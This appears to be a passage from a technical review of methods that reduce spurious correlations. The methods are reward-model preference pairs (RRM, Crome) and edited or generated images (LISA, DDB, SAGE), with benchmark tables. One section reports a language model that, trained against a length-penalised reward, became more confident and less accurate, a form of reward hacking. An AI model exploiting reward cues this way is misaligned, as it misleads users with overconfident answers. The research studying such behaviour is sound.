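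These edits were inaccurate, but the errors were fairly harmless because they left the core features unchanged. But a language model that rewrites a clinical note might drop a symptom, removing some of the evidence for the label. Poor generation can also reduce accuracy. In the restaurant experiment, the unmatched examples lowered it on both versions of the data.

### Preference data for reward models

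Developers train many language models with a reward model, which scores responses and learns from human preferences. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. A common loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r is the score. If people usually prefer the longer response, the reward model may learn to score length, and a language model trained on its scores will then write longer responses.

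Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, add preference pairs to a reward model's training data without writing any new text. They combine each prompt with responses to two other prompts. A response to the prompt itself always beats a response to another prompt, even if people rejected the first and preferred the second in their original pairs. Two responses to other prompts count as a tie. As a result, length, bold type and stock phrases have little relation to which response wins in the added pairs. Each original pair yields 14 new ones, and they keep only those that an ordinary reward model gets noticeably wrong.

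*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, which also edits the responses. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. But making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the edit can introduce a length cue. To counter this, Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.

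| Added pair | Label | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| RRM: a response to this prompt and one to another prompt | The response to this prompt wins | Break cues that don't depend on the prompt |
| RRM: two responses to other prompts | Tie | Break the same cues |
| Crome: an answer and an edited version | The better version wins | Strengthen core features |
| Crome: two answers to an unrelated question | Tie | Break cues such as length, including those the edits introduce |

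Both teams measured how often their reward models pick the better response on RewardBench. The results below are for models that both teams built on Gemma-2-9B but trained on different data.

| Experiment and method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu: ordinary training | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| Liu: RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
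| Srivastava: ordinary training | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| Srivastava: RRM | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Srivastava: Crome | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

RRM improved hard chat in both experiments, but its effects on safety and reasoning reversed between the two, so they seem to depend on the training data. Crome's gains in safety and reasoning were more consistent across models, but it sometimes did worse than RRM on hard chat, for example by 3.1 percentage points with Qwen2.5-7B.

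RRM also reduced the preference for length. When a reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the average length was 2,992 characters with ordinary training and 1,770 with RRM. The win rate against GPT-4, corrected for length, rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. In another test, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred training responses. RRM was less likely than the ordinary model to choose responses with this phrase.

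### Cues that the added pairs leave in place

A reward model can agree with every added pair and still use length, although Liu and colleagues' Proposition 3.2 states that, with these pairs, cues that don't depend on the prompt have no causal effect on the preference. For example, the model could give the same low score to all off-topic responses (those written for other prompts) and score on-topic responses by length. An on-topic response would then always beat an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses would tie. But the model would still pick the longer of two on-topic responses, which is the choice it has to make in use. The shorter responses in the experiments suggest that networks don't usually learn to score this way, but the training data alone don't rule it out.

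Tie pairs added little to RRM. Without them, the length-corrected win rate of a language model trained on RRM's preferences fell from 52.5% to 51.7%, while the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, rose from 8.31 to 8.44. Tie pairs seem to matter more for Crome, where every version with them beat the version without. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites a paper by Moya and colleagues that proposes "tie training" against spurious correlations in preference learning.

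Crome also has a theorem that, in an idealised model, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The theorem assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a core feature doesn't change a spurious one. But Crome uses tie pairs because better answers may also be longer, which conflicts with the second assumption.

Two papers from 2026 change how the reward model represents a response. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* separates the intention behind a prompt from features of the response that don't depend on that intention. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* separates core from spurious parts of the representation and reports that scores become less sensitive to length and to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

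Removing one cue can lead a language model to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a length penalty. Its responses became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

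Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction of a reward's bias from one that shifts the bias to another cue, even if the true quality of every response is known. The difference appears only in the responses that a language model produces after optimising the corrected reward. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in those responses, along with correctness. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out a shift to another cue.

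Their experiment uses a length penalty rather than added pairs, so it doesn't show that RRM or Crome has this problem. But Liu and colleagues' main tests of spurious cues measure only length and one planted phrase, so they would miss a shift towards a more confident tone.

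## Do edited and generated images remove spurious cues?

As with text, a developer can edit a photograph to change either a spurious cue, such as the background, or the core feature, which also changes the label. The iWildCam experiments replaced backgrounds by cutting and pasting. Newer methods use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, guided by a text prompt. These models can repaint part of a photograph (inpainting) or generate a new image.

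### Mixing pairs of photographs

An older method, LISA, needs no image generator. Yao and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. Like Mixup, it blends two training images and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mixup pairs images at random, but LISA uses only two kinds of pair:

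- Same label, different domain: LISA blends a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land. The label stays "waterbird", but the background is part water and part land.
- Same domain, different label: LISA blends a waterbird on water with a landbird on water. The background stays the same, but the label is part waterbird and part landbird.

If λ is equally likely to favour either image, the background does not predict the label in either kind of blend. Yao and colleagues report that LISA consistently beat competing methods on nine benchmarks.

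LISA requires a domain label for every training image and some images that break the correlation. In Waterbirds, every same-label blend of waterbirds contains one of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. MetaShift, a benchmark of cats and dogs, has no such images. Its training cats appear with sofas or beds, its training dogs with benches or bikes, and its test animals with shelves. No training background contains both animals, so LISA cannot blend a cat with a dog that has the same background, and its same-label blends only mix sofas with beds or benches with bikes. This may be why LISA's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift is only 59.8%, below that of ordinary training.

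### Repainting the background

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, give every training image new backgrounds:

1. A detector finds the object from its class name, and a segmentation model outlines it.
2. A diffusion model repaints everything outside the outline four times. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest.
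3. The original bird goes back on top, with a slightly shrunken and blurred outline so that it blends in.
4. If the detector can't find the object in the new image, the developer discards it.

Each bird gets two water backgrounds and two land backgrounds, regardless of its label. The original images stay in the training set, so some correlation remains. The background matches the bird in about 59% of the enlarged set, compared with 95% of the original images.

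Yadav and colleagues first pre-train the network contrastively on pairs of images that show the same bird against different backgrounds, which encourages it to represent the bird. They then fine-tune it with labels using GroupDRO, which minimises the worst group's loss.

The contrastive step seems to matter more than the extra images. Removing it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.5% to 89.6%. The same paper reports 91.6% for GroupDRO without generated images, so adding the images as ordinary training examples may not have helped.

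### Repainting the object

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, keep the background and repaint the animal. Their method, diffusion-driven balancing (DDB), works as follows:

1. For each class, the generator learns a new text token from 20 to 40 images, preferably from rare groups.
2. The developer selects the training images on which an ordinary model has the lowest loss. These usually have the typical background. Of 1,300 landbirds selected from Waterbirds, only 8 had water behind them.
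3. A segmentation model outlines the bird, and the generator repaints that area as the other kind of bird. A landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest, with the label "waterbird".
4. A filter removes unsuccessful images, and the ordinary model trains further on the rest together with the originals.

Like the label-changing edits of film reviews, this requires knowing which part of the input determines the label, but not which cue is spurious.

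### Generating whole images for rare groups

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) starts from the observation that images with the same background tend to have similar features in CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. It uses neither group labels nor segmentation.

1. Within each class, an algorithm clusters the training images by their CLIP features.
2. Each cluster gets its own text token, and a diffusion model trains on prompts that combine the class name with the token.
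3. The model generates as many new images as there are originals, drawing more often on rare clusters. A classifier trains on both sets.
4. The model also generates a small set with equal numbers from every group of similar clusters. The developer freezes the classifier's features and retrains only its last layer on this set.

The fourth step is a version of deep feature reweighting (DFR), which normally requires real images with group labels. DFR is based on the idea that an ordinary network often learns the core features but gives them too little weight in its last layer.

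Luo and colleagues tested the two uses of generated images separately. In CelebA, the second benchmark in the table, the task is to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 6% of the blond training images show men. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Use of the generated images | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Extra training images | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
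| Retraining the last layer (best of three set sizes) | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Both | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the gain came from retraining the last layer. The size of the retraining set also mattered. On Waterbirds, the three sizes gave 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9%, and a developer without group labels has no obvious way to tell which size is best.

### How many images does each group need?

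These methods all try to make rare groups more common. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the groups have to be exactly equal in size. They change the groups' proportions rather than generating images with a diffusion model.

In one study's linear model, the core and spurious features are Gaussian, and the classifier is the best one for the training distribution. When both features are equally informative, training on balanced data gives 92.1% accuracy on balanced test data. A tenth of all the training mixtures tested gave at least 91.8%.

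The best classifier ignores the background if the two classes are equally common and the background has the same distribution in both. For example, 90% of waterbirds and 90% of landbirds could be on land. The two groups on water would then each contain only 5% of the data, but with unlimited data the best classifier would be the same as with four equal groups.

Pan and colleagues also calculated which change in the proportions would raise average group accuracy fastest. They compared making this change with moving directly towards balance, adding the same number of examples in each case. Their method had higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, for example 73.2% against 65.8% on a version of Waterbirds. However, they chose starting points where the theory predicted a large difference. The calculation also requires an initial model's accuracy on each group, which they measured on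 test data.

Balancing groups exactly can lower worst-group accuracy when it means repeating a few images many times. In one experiment, ordinary oversampling repeated 28 rare images until there were 6,404, and worst-group accuracy fell from 37.6% to 36.6%. With the proportions that Pan and colleagues calculated, the rare group grew to only 857 images, and worst-group accuracy was 54.1%.

### How do the methods compare?

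The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 networks. A range means the papers report different figures for the same method. DaC, a 2024 method, recombines parts of real training images.

| Method | Group labels in training set | Group labels or balanced data in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | 70.8–74.6% | 42.2–44.6% | 61.3–67.0% |
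| GroupDRO | Yes | Yes | 89.9–91.6% | 88.9% | 67.1% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | No | Yes, and trains on them | 92.3–92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| LISA | Yes | Yes | 89.2% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| DaC | No | Yes | 92.3–92.4% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| DDB | No | Yes | 88.4–93.0% | 85.8% | 78.2–81.2% |
| New backgrounds with contrastive training | Yes | Yes | 92.5% | – | 81.7% |
| SAGE | No | No | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
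| Data allocation | Yes | Yes | 73.2–90.5% * | 64.0–80.2% * | – |

\* These figures were measured after 15 steps from three deliberately skewed starting points, on the team's own variants of the data, and are not comparable with the rest.

On Waterbirds, generated images have no clear advantage over last-layer retraining, which takes much less compute. On CelebA, the methods that use generated images score below GroupDRO, last-layer retraining and LISA. SAGE's results are still notable because it uses no group labels. The best earlier method without group labels scored 88.7% on Waterbirds and 78.0% on CelebA.

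Generated images help most on MetaShift. No training image breaks the correlation, so reweighting the training groups can't break it, but a generator can produce a cat on a bench. However, DaC, which uses no generator, scores almost as well as SAGE. The MetaShift test set is also small, with 201 cats and 259 dogs, so one cat changes the accuracy on cats by half a percentage point.

The two results for DDB on Waterbirds differ by almost five points. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report 93.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while Yadav and colleagues report 88.4%. That standard deviation comes from three runs of the final training stage, so it doesn't seem to include variation from generating new images, which could be large. When the DDB team learned the text tokens from 10, 20, 30 and 40 images, worst-group accuracy was 90.5%, 89.9%, 93.0% and 90.3%, respectively.

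### Generators that repeat the correlation

A generator trained on images where waterbirds mostly appear over water will probably place them over water too, so prompting it for "a photo of a waterbird" adds images without weakening the correlation. Luo and colleagues tested this kind of prompt with an unmodified diffusion model. Worst-group accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 44.1% on CelebA, and rose from 64.2% to 65.6% on MetaShift. These results come from a single random seed, and poor image quality could also explain them. Labeling the backgrounds in a sample of the generated images and counting how often they match the class would be a more direct check.

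Drawing more images from rare clusters reduced the problem, but this works only if the clusters separate images by the spurious feature. Luo and colleagues found that 93.7% of Waterbirds images had the most common background in their cluster, and 98.2% of CelebA images had the most common gender in theirs. The Waterbirds figure is less impressive because putting each class in a single cluster would already give 86%, compared with only 58% on CelebA.

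### Segmentation errors

If the outline misses the animal, repainting the background can erase the animal without changing the label. If the outline is too large, some of the old background remains. Repainting the animal instead of the background can leave the original animal in place under a new label.

DDB's filter removed 41% of the repainted landbirds and 35% of the repainted waterbirds, which suggests that repainting is unreliable. On MetaShift, it removed 75% of the dogs repainted as cats, because many of the dogs were tiny or missing from the photograph. In CelebA, bald people and people wearing hats caused similar problems. Filtering raised worst-group accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0% on Waterbirds, from 81.7% to 85.8% on CelebA and from 80.6% to 81.2% on MetaShift.

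However, the filter works only if the ordinary model already uses the core feature to some extent. It keeps an image only if that model becomes less confident in the old class and the repainted area contributes enough to the new one. If the model used only the background, which the edit leaves unchanged, its prediction would stay the same and the filter would reject even perfect edits.

Yadav and colleagues instead check that a detector can still find the object. They reduced NICO++ to foxes and wolves in different surroundings. Failed detections left the enlarged training set about 17% smaller than if every image and its four copies had been included. This check can catch a missing animal, but probably not a strip of old background left around an animal.

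### Traces of editing

Repainted areas may have unusual textures or blurred edges that a network can learn to recognise, and in DDB these could become a misleading cue. After filtering, about 93% of the waterbirds on land and about 80% of the landbirds on water in the training set are repainted. A network could therefore learn to predict the bird from the background, but reverse that prediction when it detects repainting. This would lower the training loss without improving accuracy on real photographs. DDB's high worst-group accuracy on unedited test images suggests that its networks mostly don't learn this rule.

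Yadav and colleagues give both Waterbirds classes the same set of new backgrounds, which makes traces of editing about equally common in each class. FFR (2024) trains first on balanced synthetic images and then on real ones, so the two are never mixed in training. A developer could check for traces directly by training a classifier to distinguish edited images from originals, as Kaushik and colleagues did with film reviews, and then comparing how often each combination of class and background is edited.

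### Replacing one shortcut with another

Image models can also swap one spurious feature for another, as the language model trained with a length penalty did. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found this even with some methods designed to prevent shortcuts. They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. Each class has 4,000 training images, so any imbalance comes from the shortcuts. Because each image has a label for both shortcuts, one can measure accuracy when either or both are misleading. They also built ImageNet-W to test whether models rely on watermarks, and found that nearly all modern vision models do.

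A linear example shows how this happens. Let the label be 1 or −1. The core feature is the label plus noise of variance 1, while the background and a watermark are each the label plus noise of variance 1/4, with all noise independent. With unlimited data, least squares gives the core feature a weight of 0.10 and each spurious feature a weight of 0.40. If augmentation replaces the background with a random value, the background's weight falls to zero, but the watermark's rises to 0.67 and the core feature's rises to only 0.17.

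| Correlation that reverses in deployment | Error without augmentation | Error with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Background | 36.9% | 1.3% |
| Watermark | 36.9% | 91.0% |
| Both | 99.0% | 91.0% |

After the augmentation, the model performs much worse when the watermark is misleading, because the background no longer offsets it. A test that reverses only the background would miss this failure, and the augmentation would appear to have solved the problem.

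Waterbirds records only one spurious feature, so its worst-group accuracy can't show whether a model has replaced one shortcut with another. *MiMu* (2025) adds watermarks to image data for this reason. It proposes a method for handling several shortcuts at once and reports better accuracy under distribution shift without a loss on ordinary test data. Pan and colleagues also tested their allocation method on a version of UrbanCars with eight groups, where it improved accuracy faster than moving directly towards balance. Both methods are promising, but neither set of results shows that a model has stopped using unmeasured shortcuts.

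### Classes that lose accuracy

An augmentation can raise average accuracy and still harm some classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022), adding random crops when training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet lowered accuracy on one class, barn spiders, from 68% to 46%. Average accuracy can hide such losses, so a developer choosing the strength of augmentation has to compare accuracy class by class.

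Later work explains some of the accuracy losses that augmentation causes in individual classes. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* that most of the affected classes were ambiguous, hard to distinguish from other classes, or often photographed together with them. Some apparent errors disappeared when they allowed an image to have several correct labels. Adjusting the augmentation for particular classes recovered some of the remaining lost accuracy.

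Methods that target the worst group can also harm a whole class. On CelebA, DDB raised worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 85.8%, but average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 87.3%. About 87% of the test images show people who are not blond, so if the averages are over all test images, accuracy on this class must have fallen from at least 95% to at most 88%. The training data for DDB were also balanced by class, which may explain some of the decline. Last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy less on CelebA, to 91.3%, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.3%.
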